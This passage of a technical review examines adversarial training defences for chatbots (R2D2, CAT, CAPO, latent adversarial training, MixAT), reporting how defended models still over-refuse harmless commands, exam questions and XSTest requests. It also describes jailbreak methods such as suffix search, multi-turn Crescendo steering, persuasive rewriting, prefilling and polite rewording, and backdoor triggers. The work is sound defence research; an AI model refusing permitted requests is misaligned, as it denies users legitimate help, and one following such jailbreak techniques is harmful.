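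Relying on this clue also weakened the defence, because politeness made R2D2 more willing to answer some harmful requests. On a set of 40 politely worded HarmBench behaviours, R2D2's ASR was 12.5%, compared with 52.5% for Zephyr. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that the judge had labelled several harmful answers safe, so the true rates may be higher.

It is harder to say how far the over-refusal extends. The 40 requests deliberately imitate HarmBench, and R2D2 answered 17 of them, which gives a Wilson interval of 29% to 58% for its answer rate even on requests of exactly this type. Xhonneux and colleagues also gave R2D2 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. It refused 308 of them, or 5.4%, while Zephyr refused none. The rate is probably lower because exam questions don't read like HarmBench commands. But chatbot users often write commands, and a product that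 refused to explain how to bake a cake would be close to unusable for them.

### Why the benchmarks missed it

Before a chatbot receives a user's message, software wraps it in a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Training on conversations teaches the model to behave as an assistant within these markers. Without them, it acts more like a program that continues a document.

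Safety tests normally use the chat template because they are meant to imitate a user talking to a chatbot. The standard versions of MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions, leave it out. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that researchers were therefore measuring safety and usefulness with the model in different modes. No real service could switch the template on for harmful requests and off for harmless ones.

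Without the template, R2D2's scores looked normal. It scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly above Zephyr's 60.3%, and about five points below Zephyr on each of the two ARC tests. ARC could not have revealed a refusal with or without the template, because the test program only compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers and counts the most probable one as its choice.

This doesn't fully explain why Mazeika and colleagues missed the problem. They measured usefulness with MT-Bench, which does use the template, and R2D2 scored 5.74 when Xhonneux and colleagues repeated the test. Xhonneux and colleagues again point to phrasing, since MT-Bench contains few HarmBench-style commands and so rarely triggers the refusals. A developer checking for over-refusal would need both the template and harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones in training.

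Xhonneux and colleagues somewhat overstate the case when they conclude that R2D2 cannot be useful and robust at the same time. The model gave passable answers on MT-Bench with the template on, and it answered about 95% of the MMLU questions in chat format. But its MT-Bench score of 5.74 is a poor measure of usefulness for a model that refuses more than half of a list of harmless commands. The low ASR is also weaker evidence of robustness, because a model that refuses most requests phrased in a certain way will look safe on any benchmark that uses that phrasing.

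### Small models and attacks over several turns

The attacks used to test R2D2 all fit into a single message. Wang and colleagues' tests included Crescendo, a multi-message attack that starts with a harmless conversation and gradually steers it towards the harmful request. They studied small models of the kind that can run on a phone, where there may be too little computing power for a separate content filter and the model's own refusals matter more.

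They tested five defences, including adversarial training, which they define as fine-tuning on malicious prompts paired with safe responses. This definition is looser than R2D2's, because the prompts do not have to change as the model does. The training made the models more robust against attacks similar to those in the training data, but this robustness generalised poorly to Crescendo.

This resembles R2D2's trouble with PAIR and TAP, and the multi-turn format probably makes it worse. A training example with one malicious prompt and one refusal teaches the model to react to that prompt. In a Crescendo conversation, the user starts with harmless messages and then asks for only slightly more than the model has already given, so no message has to resemble anything the model has learned to refuse.

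The results for small models need careful interpretation, because an attack can also fail when the model is too weak to follow it. MobiLlama-0.5B, one of the smallest models in the study, complied with 52.9% of harmful requests sent directly but only 1.4% under Crescendo, which leaves a defence almost nothing to improve. Wang and colleagues checked the answers and found that models of this type tend to lose track of what the attacker wants. Before any extra training, Crescendo succeeded nearly half the time against many of the more capable small models, such as Qwen2.5-3B at 47.1%, so the poor transfer leaves them vulnerable to the attack.

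## May 2024: CAT and CAPO replace token search with shifts of embeddings

R2D2 made token search practical by running only a few steps of it at a time. In May 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the token search in the inner step with changes to the request's embeddings. An embedding is a vector that can move by any small amount, so the program can follow the gradient directly, as an attacker does with the pixels of an image.

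No user could send these shifted embeddings, because no tokens correspond to them. It was therefore unclear whether a model trained to refuse under such attacks would also refuse under attacks made of real text.

### Shifting the embeddings

Suppose a harmful request x has n tokens, and E(v) is the embedding of token v. The attack adds a separate vector δ to each embedding, so the model receives

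E(v₁) + δ₁, E(v₂) + δ₂, …, E(vₙ) + δₙ, where ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every i

Here ‖δᵢ‖ is the length of the vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and ε is the perturbation radius. Xhonneux and colleagues measure ε relative to the average length of the model's token embeddings, so with ε = 0.05, each embedding can move by at most 5% of that average. The attack adds no suffix and only shifts the embeddings of the request's tokens.

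Within this limit, the program looks for the shifts that make the harmful answer most probable. It holds the weights fixed and repeats one update ten times:

δ ← δ + α × sign(∇ log p(harmful answer | x + δ))

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to δ, α is a small step size, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative. Each step therefore moves every number in every embedding by α in whichever direction makes the harmful answer more probable. In Mistral 7B, whose embeddings have 4,096 entries, a step with α = 0.0001 moves each embedding a distance of 0.0001 × √4096 = 0.0064. The standard version of this search, projected gradient descent, also shortens any shift longer than ε. Fu and Wang say continuous training is efficient because projected gradient descent is fast.

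GCG is slower because each step in R2D2 tests 512 token swaps before making one. The gradient is accurate for a small shift of the embeddings, so an embedding attack can skip this testing and shift all the tokens at once. Each embedding step needs one forward pass (computing the model's output) and one backward pass (computing the gradient). Ten steps take 20 passes, while R2D2's five GCG steps on one test case take 2,570, or 128.5 times as many. The ten embedding steps also complete an attack, whereas the five GCG steps only advance a search that continues later in the run.

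Shifting embeddings is faster than searching for tokens, but the set S of changes that training protects against in the min-max formula contains hardly any real text. Unrelated vectors with thousands of entries are nearly at right angles, so two unrelated embeddings of average length lie about 1.41 average lengths apart, or about 28 times an ε of 0.05. Swapping one word for an unrelated one would therefore usually take the prompt far outside S. A suffix also adds tokens, which shifting the existing ones cannot do. Even a perfect result on the training attacks would not guarantee any protection against GCG. Only tests can show whether there is any, and the theory that tries to explain it came later.

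### CAT's loss and its cut-offs

CAT has the same three terms as R2D2:

loss = ½ × [−log p(refusal)] + ½ × log p(harmful answer) − log p(ordinary answer)

The program computes the first two terms, toward and away, on the attacked request. The refusal is always the same short apology. The third term, the utility loss, is computed on UltraChat conversations, which make up seven of every eight training examples.

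CAT's away term differs from R2D2's −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the harmful answer. How hard each term pushes depends on its gradient with respect to log p, which is p/(1 − p) for R2D2's term and always 1 for CAT's.

| p(harmful answer) | R2D2's away term | Its gradient | CAT's away term | Its gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 1 | −0.69 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.11 | −2.30 | 1 |
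| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.01 | −4.61 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | −9.21 | 1 |

R2D2's term has almost no effect once p falls to 0.01, and a long target phrase may start at roughly that probability. Xhonneux and colleagues tried this version and couldn't find a model that was both robust and somewhat useful.

CAT's term has the opposite fault. It keeps pushing the model away from the harmful answer however improbable that answer already is. A term with the same fault probably made Alpaca repeat a single token in 2023. Xhonneux and colleagues saw a milder form of that failure in early runs, where the away term tended to dominate and the models stopped answering harmless requests.

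They therefore added cut-offs. Once the away term falls below −5, or the toward term below 0.5, the program cuts that term's gradient to a thousandth. These values correspond to a probability of 0.7% for the harmful answer and 61% for the refusal. The cut-offs make sense only if the program averages log p over the tokens of the answer. If −5 were instead the total over 20 tokens, each token would have a probability of about 0.78, and the model would still produce the whole phrase.

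The inequality in the paper's cut-off formula is the wrong way round. As written, the formula would weaken the gradient above the threshold and restore it below. The paper's text and listed settings leave little doubt about what was intended, but anyone who implemented the method from the formula alone would get nearly the opposite.

### CAPO's preference loss

CAPO has no utility data. It adapts a relative of DPO, the method that teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Here the better answer is the refusal, the worse one is the harmful answer, and the model has to keep its preference under attack. The loss compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original:

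h = log [p(refusal) / p₀(refusal)] − log [p(harmful answer) / p₀(harmful answer)]

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

The probabilities p come from the current model on the attacked request, and p₀ from the original model on the request without an attack. β sets the target size of the preference for the refusal. With β = 0.25, the loss is zero when h = 2, which means that the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's is e² (about 7.4) times as high in the current model under attack as in the original model without an attack.

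Suppose the original model gives the refusal a probability of 0.5 and the harmful answer 0.02 on the plain request.

| State of the current model under attack | p(refusal) | p(harmful answer) | h | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.1 | 0.4 | −4.6 | 43.6 |
| Gap of 2 reached | 0.8 | 0.0043 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmful answer pushed down further | 0.8 | 0.0001 | 5.8 | 14.2 |

In the last row the loss rises again, although the model has become safer. The square penalises overshooting as well as falling short, so CAPO needs no separate cut-off. (DPO's own loss always rewards a larger gap. The squared version, identity preference optimisation or IPO, comes from Azar and colleagues, and Xhonneux and colleagues chose it because it overfits less.)

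They did not attack the frozen copy because doing so made training unstable. They guess that its probabilities on the plain request are roughly what a safe model's should be, so those probabilities serve as a fixed standard.

According to Xhonneux and colleagues, the comparison with the original model also keeps CAPO from collapsing into refusing everything, which is why it can do without utility data. This is only partly convincing, because the loss is computed only on harmful requests and would not reflect damage to the model's answers to ordinary questions. The comparison protects those answers indirectly, since the loss does little to change the weights further once the gap reaches 2. Tests of usefulness have to show whether this is enough.

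### How much cheaper it is

Xhonneux and colleagues say their methods need at least 299 times less computation than R2D2. They counted the forward and backward passes in a whole training run and got 165,632,000 for R2D2, 552,960 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. The figure of 299 comes from the comparison with CAPO, and R2D2's count is about 708 times CAT's.

Both ratios depend on which settings are used for R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues took theirs from R2D2's code repository, which gives 2,000 iterations with 32 attacked prompts in each. Mazeika and colleagues describe a run of 500 iterations with 8 attacked prompts in each, which requires a sixteenth of the search. With the same counting method, and still including 224 ordinary conversations per iteration, R2D2's total drops to about 10.5 million passes.

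| Method | Passes | R2D2 needs, on repository settings | R2D2 needs, on the published settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPO | 552,960 | 299 times as many | 19 times as many |
| CAT | 234,000 | 708 times as many | 45 times as many |

The published run is the better basis because its settings come with a reported training time. So "at least 299" passes is too high, but a 19- to 45-fold reduction is still large.

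The gap is larger in measured time. Xhonneux and colleagues report 3.2 seconds per weight update on one A100, or about 42 minutes for CAT's 780 updates. R2D2 took 128 GPU-hours, about 185 times as much GPU time. Some of that gap comes from differences outside the inner step. R2D2 updated all of the model's weights on eight GPUs, while CAT trains LoRA adapters (small matrices added to the model while its own weights stay fixed) on a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight. The timing is also rough, because Xhonneux and colleagues give the same 3.2 seconds for CAPO, whose updates need five times as many passes.

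With CAT, testing a model takes longer than training it. Forty GCG attacks at 20 minutes each come to more than 13 GPU-hours.

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later comparison, using language models trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker adds ten tokens to a review to flip the verdict. The table gives computation in trillions of arithmetic operations per 512-token training example, and GCG's success rate on 100 reviews.

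| Model | Computation, R2D2 | Computation, CAT | GCG, no defence | GCG, R2D2 | GCG, CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 161.7 | 32.2 | 97% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 331.2 | 75.9 | 99% | 35% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,750.4 | 184.5 | 97% | 58% | 8% |

Here R2D2 takes between 4 and 20 times as much computation as CAT. On the two smaller models, CAT gives the same protection with a fifth to a quarter of the computation. CAT looks far better on Llama, but He and colleagues limited the rounds of R2D2 training to what their resources allowed and note that more might have helped. They also spread the Llama searches over smaller training batches, which increases the computation per example. Classifiers have no refusals to learn, so the comparison is more informative about how much computation the two inner steps need than about jailbreaks.

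Their cost formula shows where CAT's remaining computation goes. For a model with N weights and an input of T tokens, a forward pass takes about 2NT operations, and so does a backward pass that only computes gradients for the input. Ten attack steps therefore take 40NT. The weight update takes about 8NT, so the attack accounts for five-sixths of the total. (In CAT as Xhonneux and colleagues run it on chatbots, the share is closer to half, because most of the examples are ordinary conversations that nobody attacks.)

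He and colleagues reduced the computation spent on the attack by running it on a smaller copy of the model, made by removing a quarter of the neurons in some of the layers' components. They then trained the full model on the attacks they found. Together with a weight update that takes less computation, this saved 29.6% of the computation of latent adversarial training, a relative of CAT that shifts vectors in a middle layer, but it usually gave weaker protection. GCG succeeded on 15% of reviews against their Llama model, compared with 8% for CAT. When they removed half of the neurons, GCG's success rate against Pythia rose from 33% to 89%, because attacks on the smaller copy no longer worked on the full model, which therefore learned little from them.

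### Results on five chatbots

Xhonneux and colleagues applied CAT to five open-weight chatbots and CAPO to two of them, Google's Gemma 2B and Microsoft's 3.8-billion-weight Phi-3-Mini. They attacked the trained models with GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR on the same 40 HarmBench requests as R2D2. The "harmless" column gives the share of their 40 harmless commands that the model answered.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless | MMLU | MT-Bench |
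|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% | 38.9% | 5.76 |
| with CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% | 38.3% | 4.64 |
| with CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% | 37.5% | 4.58 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% | 69.4% | 8.14 |
| with CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% | 67.3% | 7.39 |
| with CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 67.2% | 7.53 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% | 54.3% | 6.74 |
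| with CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% | 50.7% | 5.81 |
| Zephyr 7B | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% | 60.3% | 7.28 |
| with CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% | 56.7% | 5.51 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 97.5% | 43.2% | 6.27 |
| with CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% | 43.0% | 6.04 |
| R2D2, for comparison | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% | 61.7% | 5.74 |

The Zephyr model was almost certainly trained with CAT, although the paper's results table labels it CAPO. The text discusses it as CAT, the settings for CAPO cover only Gemma and Phi-3, and other tables mark it "UL", which fits C-AdvUL, Xhonneux and colleagues' name for CAT in the abstract on the NeurIPS site. Its 99% on harmless requests must also be an error, since 39 answers out of 40 would be 97.5%.

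Training against shifted embeddings also protected the models against token attacks. As the first column shows, GCG's success rate fell on every model, in most cases to 5% or less, although none of them had been trained on optimised suffixes. The protection was weakest on Mistral, where GCG's successes still fell from 35 to 7.

The results are much less consistent against PAIR, which rewrites the whole request. Phi-3 with CAPO resisted every attempt, while Phi-3 with CAT complied as often as it had before adversarial training. Mistral with CAT complied in 31 of 40 cases, compared with 36 before, a difference that could easily be chance. CAT's training attacks change every token of the request, while R2D2's only add a suffix, so CAT might be expected to do better than R2D2 against PAIR. The results for Zephyr fit that expectation, but those for Mistral don't.

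The Zephyr and Mistral chatbots both come from the Mistral 7B base model and went through CAT with almost the same settings. The listed difference is the radius ε, which was 0.075 for Zephyr and 0.05 for Mistral. The larger radius may explain why Zephyr resisted PAIR, but the two chatbots also had different training before CAT, and Xhonneux and colleagues did not try both radii on one model.

Zephyr's protection also came with larger losses. Its MT-Bench score fell by 1.77 points, to slightly below R2D2's. On the 5,700 MMLU questions in chat format, it refused 217, compared with 20 for Mistral with CAT and 308 for R2D2. Zephyr answers nearly every harmless command in one test, but it refused about 70% as many MMLU questions as R2D2, which the paper criticized mainly for over-refusal. Some of Zephyr's low attack success rates probably reflect a general tendency to refuse.

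Phi-3 showed the clearest over-refusal after CAT, refusing 14 of the 40 harmless commands, compared with one before training. With CAPO it refused four and was also more robust, so CAPO is the better method for this model. For Gemma, it is unclear which method is better. GCG succeeded seven times against CAPO and twice against CAT, but two equally robust models would differ by that much about 15% of the time.

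MMLU scores fell slightly, by 0.2 to 3.6 percentage points. MT-Bench, which grades conversation, fell on every model, by 0.2 to 1.8 points out of 10. Xhonneux and colleagues describe usefulness as maintained, which fits the MMLU scores, but someone who talks to these models would probably notice that most of them have become worse.

They also found that both R2D2 and their own models sometimes refuse a command but comply when the user asks politely for the same thing. CAT lowered the success rate of politely worded harmful requests on all four models they tested, for example from 42.5% to 15% on Mistral. With CAPO, Gemma's rate rose from 5% to 10%, a difference of two requests.

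### Two further attacks

CAT cut the success rate of the attack that puts many examples of compliance (64 in this test) before the request to zero on every model. Without CAT, the rate was as high as 100% on Mistral, and with R2D2 it was 42.5%. These results call for some caution because a model that answers with nonsense counts as robust. Xhonneux and colleagues judged the answers by hand after finding that some were too far from human text for the automatic judge.

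Phi-3 with CAPO complied in 17.5% of cases under this attack. According to the paper's text, this model withstood every attack tested, which is true for GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR but not for all the attacks in the full table in the appendix.

The other attack comes from Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, who had broken R2D2 every time. It also succeeded every time against Phi-3 without adversarial training, but never against Phi-3 with CAT or CAPO, or Zephyr with CAT. However, Xhonneux and colleagues ran it with the commands from its public code, and much of the attack's strength comes from adapting it to each target. Nobody had adapted it to CAT, so the 0% success rate is weaker evidence than the 100% against R2D2.

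### What the inner step contributes

Xhonneux and colleagues also trained with the same kind of preference loss as CAPO on the plain requests, a control that R2D2 lacked. The table gives the change in GCG's success rate in percentage points.

| Model | Without attacks | With ten attack steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | −2.5 | −52.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini | +2.5 | −25 |

A change of 2.5 points is one request out of 40. Learning to prefer refusals on plain requests therefore gave no measurable protection, and nearly all of the gain came from training against the attacks. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the inner step matters, but it covers only CAPO and GCG. It doesn't show how much of CAT's effect on PAIR comes from the extra refusal training.

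Xhonneux and colleagues also tried CAPO on Gemma with one attack step instead of ten, making the step as long as ε allows. GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 points, more than with ten steps, though the difference is only four requests. Scores on the usefulness tests fell slightly more than with ten steps, for example by 2.5 points on MMLU instead of 1.4. By the paper's counting method, a one-step run needs about 138,000 passes, a quarter of the usual number. If this held for larger models and other attacks, the inner step would add little computation to training. They call the experiment preliminary and tested it only against GCG.

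They trained seven Gemma models with different values of ε and β to see how these settings affect the balance between robustness and usefulness. Some models ended up robust but useless, while others were less robust and slightly more useful than the original. According to the main text, a larger ε makes the model more robust and less useful, as expected when training against stronger attacks.

According to the appendix, however, the GCG loss falls from 14.9 to almost zero and the MMLU score rises from 0 to 39% as ε increases from 0.0125 to 0.1. A GCG loss near zero means that the attack works, so a larger ε would give a useful model with no protection. This description may have the axis reversed, but then the MMLU score should be 0 at ε = 0.1, and the main Gemma model with CAPO uses that ε and scores 37.5%.

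The reported values of ε conflict. The text gives 0.1 for both Gemma and Phi-3, but the appendix lists 0.3 for both under CAT, and 0.1 for Gemma and 0.05 for Phi-3 under CAPO. The values of β for Phi-3 under CAPO also differ, with 0.25 in the table and 0.5 in the text. The larger value would halve the loss's target gap. Since ε is the method's main setting, anyone reproducing these results would have to find it by trial and error.

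Xhonneux and colleagues also argue that the two kinds of robustness go together by reporting a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075) between the loss under the embedding attack and the loss under GCG. They conclude that the embedding attack, which takes less compute, could replace GCG in testing as well as in training. For a correlation over four points, the p-value is exactly 1 − r, so r = 0.9925 gives 0.0075. Five points would give about 0.001 and three about 0.08, so the correlation must rest on four models, all of them versions of Gemma trained with CAPO. That is too few to trust the embedding attack as a substitute for GCG on a different model, and the correlation has no bearing on PAIR.

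### Later trials with weaker results

Two groups have since reported cases where continuous training did worse than training on text. He et al. gave Pythia a second task, a password check with inputs of only 12 to 20 tokens, and again let the attacker add ten tokens. GCG succeeded 92% of the time against the undefended model, 4% after R2D2, and 88% after latent adversarial training. On spam detection, where the emails have at least 100 tokens, the rates were 11% after R2D2 and 29% after latent adversarial training.

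He et al. suggest that this kind of training transfers poorly to suffixes about as long as the prompt. They did not report results for CAT on these two tasks, so their finding applies to CAT only by analogy. Poor transfer to such suffixes can't be a general rule, because HarmBench requests are also short and the CAT models resisted most GCG suffixes there.

*SecPO* (2026) concerns prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model is reading for someone else. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct ten extra vectors with each training example, starting from the embeddings of common words, and optimised them in an inner step. Across six configurations, the attack success rate ranged from 2.2% to 7.0%, compared with 1.8% for ordinary DPO on fixed attack texts.

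Unlike CAT's, this inner step adds new vectors and leaves the existing tokens unchanged. The fixed texts also worked so well that they left little room for improvement. Still, fixed prompts did at least as well here as attacks that adapt to the model, although Jain and colleagues had partly blamed fixed prompts for their failure in 2023.

### The attack without a bound

Xhonneux and colleagues also attacked their finished models through the embeddings. When the shifts stayed within ε, the trained models resisted better than the originals. Without that limit, the attack broke every model. Its loss went to zero, meaning the model became practically certain to begin the harmful answer.

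They ran this test partly to check whether the training had merely made the gradients useless to an attacker. It had not, since following the gradients directly produced a successful attack once the limit was removed. The test is weaker evidence about GCG, which has to turn the gradients into token swaps and can fail at that step.

The test also shows that the harmful answers are still in the model. CAT and CAPO make them hard to reach from embeddings near an ordinary request but leave the rest of the embedding space unprotected. An attacker needs the weights to exploit this directly, because it requires feeding vectors into the model. Someone who can only type is restricted to real tokens, but these also lie far outside ε. Testing 40 requests with a handful of search methods cannot settle whether some string of tokens reaches an unprotected region.

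## July 2024 to 2026: training against a wider range of attacks

R2D2 and CAT were both weaker against attacks unlike those used in their training, and Mazeika and colleagues had suggested training on several kinds of attack together.

*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca et al., 2025) retested the published R2D2 and CAT versions of Zephyr on 40 HarmBench requests. The tests included PAP (persuasive adversarial prompts), in which a language model rewrites the request to make it more persuasive, for example by adding a sympathetic reason for asking. The table gives the ASR.

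| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 85% | 0% | 5% |
| AutoDAN | 90% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 100% | 45% | 5% |
| PAIR | 97.5% | 7.5% | 42.5% |
| TAP | 85% | 15% | 42.5% |
| PAP | 87.5% | 65% | 40% |

PAIR's 7.5% success rate against R2D2 is hard to reconcile with the earlier measurements, most of which were close to 60%. PAIR also succeeded far more often against the same model on 40 harmful requests from XSTest, a separate collection, where its success rate was 87.5%.

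PAIR's results also vary so much by chance that a single run on 40 requests gives little information about a moderately robust model. Dékány and colleagues ran the attack three times on the CAT model, and it succeeded in 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of cases. The 10% that Xhonneux and colleagues reported for Zephyr with CAT is within that range, so the two papers' results are consistent.

### Attacks on the hidden layers

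Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, moved the attack deeper into the model. A language model processes its input in a series of layers, 32 in Llama 2 7B, and each layer adds something to the vectors it receives from the one before. CAT shifts the vectors once, before the first layer. Latent adversarial training (LAT) shifts them at later layers. If E(x) is the prompt's embeddings, f is the model up to some hidden layer, and g is the rest of the model, the two attacks are

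embedding attack: g(f(E(x) + δ))

latent attack: g(f(E(x)) + δ)

Sheshadri and colleagues expected this to help because later layers represent a prompt more abstractly. Two harmful requests with few words in common may produce similar vectors in the middle of the model, so one small shift there could imitate many differently worded attacks. But a latent attack can also create vectors that no prompt would produce, and training the model to resist those has no benefit.

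For Llama 2, they attacked layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, with a separate limit on the shift in each. The inner step looks for shifts that lower

−log p(harmful answer) − log(1 − p(refusal))

The outer step then changes the weights to lower the same expression with the two answers swapped, plus a term that preserves usefulness. The attack is targeted, meaning it aims for a particular harmful answer. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper and colleagues, posted in March 2024 and published in 2025) used an earlier, untargeted form of the method, in which the attacker only tried to make the desired answer less likely. When Sheshadri and colleagues tested the untargeted form on Llama 3, it defended about as well as the targeted form or slightly worse against most attacks, but much worse against GCG and prefilling (where the user writes the beginning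 of the model's answer).

Refusal training that combined LAT's latent attacks with embedding attacks like CAT's matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure on Llama 2 7B Chat. It needed over 700 times fewer forward and backward passes, but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. The GPU-hour figure is a better guide to the real saving because it comes from actual runs.

This doesn't show that the hidden layers were responsible. Training against embedding attacks alone had already cut GCG's success rate on Llama 2 from 16.8% to 1.9%, and PAIR's from 17.7% to 3.0%, so adding latent attacks could improve very little. Llama 3 8B had more room for improvement, but the team didn't train a version of it against embedding attacks alone.

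| Llama 3 8B | No extra training | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Many examples of compliance, with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

In the middle column, ordinary refusal training, without any attacks, removed four-fifths of GCG's successes. This is surprising because Xhonneux and colleagues ran a similar control on two smaller models and found no measurable protection. The experiments differ in the model, the loss and the data (Sheshadri and colleagues generated new harmful requests and varied refusals, while CAT uses one fixed apology), so it isn't clear which difference matters. The inner step evidently doesn't always account for most of the protection. The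 protection against PAIR did come from the inner step, since PAIR succeeded more often after refusal training alone than before it.

These numbers also depend heavily on the choice of judge. The table uses StrongREJECT, which is designed to avoid counting failed attacks as successes. With HarmBench's judge, GCG's success rate against the original Llama 3 is 59.6% instead of 19.7%, and PAIR's is 54.0% instead of 8.9%. The ranking of the methods stays much the same.

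Sheshadri and colleagues also searched for jailbreaks by hand. They found their Llama 3 model relatively hard to break, but they succeeded with a casual question that approached the subject through a school topic.

LAT's most distinctive result concerns backdoors, which are secret trigger phrases that someone has trained a model to obey. The team took five models trained to answer harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger, and tried to remove this behaviour without knowing the trigger. A separate model rated the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. For one of the five, the average rating with the trigger present was −10.1 at the start, −4.3 after DPO and 2.5 after DPO with latent attacks. Defenders can't train on a trigger they don't know, just as they can't train on a suffix nobody has discovered, so this is some evidence that shifting hidden vectors during training can substitute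 for training on undiscovered inputs.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is hard to tune, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, and Dékány and colleagues had trouble reproducing it with the published code. One of their two LAT versions of Zephyr complied with 85% of requests under the PAIR attack. The other was more robust but scored 22.9% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Their retrained Llama 3 was also clearly less robust than the model Sheshadri and colleagues had released.

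### MixAT: rephrase, then perturb

MixAT, by Dékány and colleagues, also attacks the embeddings, but it first rewrites the request with PAP and then searches the region around the rewrite. CAT searches a small region around the original request. A persuasive rewrite lies far outside that region, so training within it may do little to prepare the model for the rewrite.

For each batch of training examples, the program uses either rewrites or the plain requests, with equal probability. It then runs ten steps of CAT's embedding attack and updates the weights with CAT's loss. The rewrites use 40 persuasion strategies, and generating them through a commercial model cost less than $1 per training run.

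To compare defences, the team introduced a stricter measure, the at-least-one attack success rate (ALO-ASR). It is the share of requests on which at least one attack in the test succeeds. Suppose a tester tries three attacks on five requests:

| Request | GCG | PAIR | PAP | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success | – | – | Success |
| B | Success | Success | – | Success |
| C | – | Success | – | Success |
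| D | – | – | Success | Success |
| E | – | – | – | – |
| Rate | 40% | 40% | 20% | 80% |

No single attack succeeds more than 40% of the time, but someone who tries all three gets an answer to four out of five requests. The ALO-ASR is never lower than the best single attack's success rate, and it is higher whenever another attack works on a request where the best one fails. It is closer to what a developer needs to know, since a real attacker can try several methods. It also rises as the tester adds attacks that succeed on new requests, so two ALO-ASRs are comparable only if they cover the same attacks.

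The abstract reports an ALO-ASR below 20% for MixAT and above 50% for earlier defences. The next table shows results for six models and uses the retrained version of CAT. XSTest contains 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The last three columns give the share of these that each model answered.

| Model | ALO-ASR, no defence | CAT | MixAT | XSTest, no defence | CAT | MixAT |
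|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100% | 67.5% | 15% | 98.8% | 50.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 82.5% | 25% | 98.0% | 48.4% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 82.5% | 12.5% | 94.4% | 73.2% | 59.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 95% | 52.5% | 99.2% | 68.8% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 92.5% | 15% | 99.2% | 52.4% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 82.5% | 7.5% | 98.8% | 42.0% | 47.2% |

MixAT improves on CAT by a large margin on every model, but the abstract oversimplifies the results. MixAT's ALO-ASR does not get below 20% on Llama 3 and Mistral. Among the earlier defenses, the LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues released has an ALO-ASR of 40%, and CAT's rate on Zephyr was 70%, 40% and 55% in three repetitions of the attacks. These tests used only 40 requests, so MixAT's 15% on Zephyr has a Wilson interval of 7% to 29%. A larger test on 240 requests gave 6.7% for MixAT and 56.2%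 for CAT, but it left out GCG, which would have taken six days per model.

MixAT's remaining weakness is suffix attacks. PAIR, TAP, PAP and AutoDAN failed on every request against the MixAT-trained Zephyr, while GCG succeeded on 12.5%. On Llama 3, GCG succeeded on 22.5% of requests against MixAT and 7.5% against CAT, although a gap that large would appear about 11% of the time between two equally robust models. MixAT did better than CAT on some of the other models and slightly worse on Mistral. Overall, MixAT adds protection against rewritten requests but not much against suffixes.

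The team mostly fixed this by making 10% of the training examples GCG suffixes, which lowered the ALO-ASR to 7.5% on Zephyr and 15% on Llama 3. The paper reports a fivefold increase in training time in one place and an eightfold increase in another. Its own timings show a nearly eightfold increase, from about 2 hours to 16 on the same processor. Even a small share of real suffixes therefore brings back much of the extra training time that CAT was meant to avoid.

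Over-refusal is the main drawback of MixAT. Zephyr, which the team used to make most of its design choices, still answers 74% of the harmless XSTest requests. The other five models answer between 40% and 59%, and four of them answer fewer than they do with CAT. MixAT also weakens conversation, lowering the MT-Bench score of Qwen2.5 14B from 85.3 to 62.3 out of 100, compared with 71.8 for CAT. The claim that MixAT offers a better balance of robustness and usefulness is fair for Zephyr, but for the other models it depends on how much a developer minds refusing harmless questions.

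Some of this is due to chance. Three Zephyr models trained with identical settings answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the XSTest requests, with no difference in ALO-ASR. A developer could train several versions and keep the one that refuses least.

### What makes MixAT work, and what it costs

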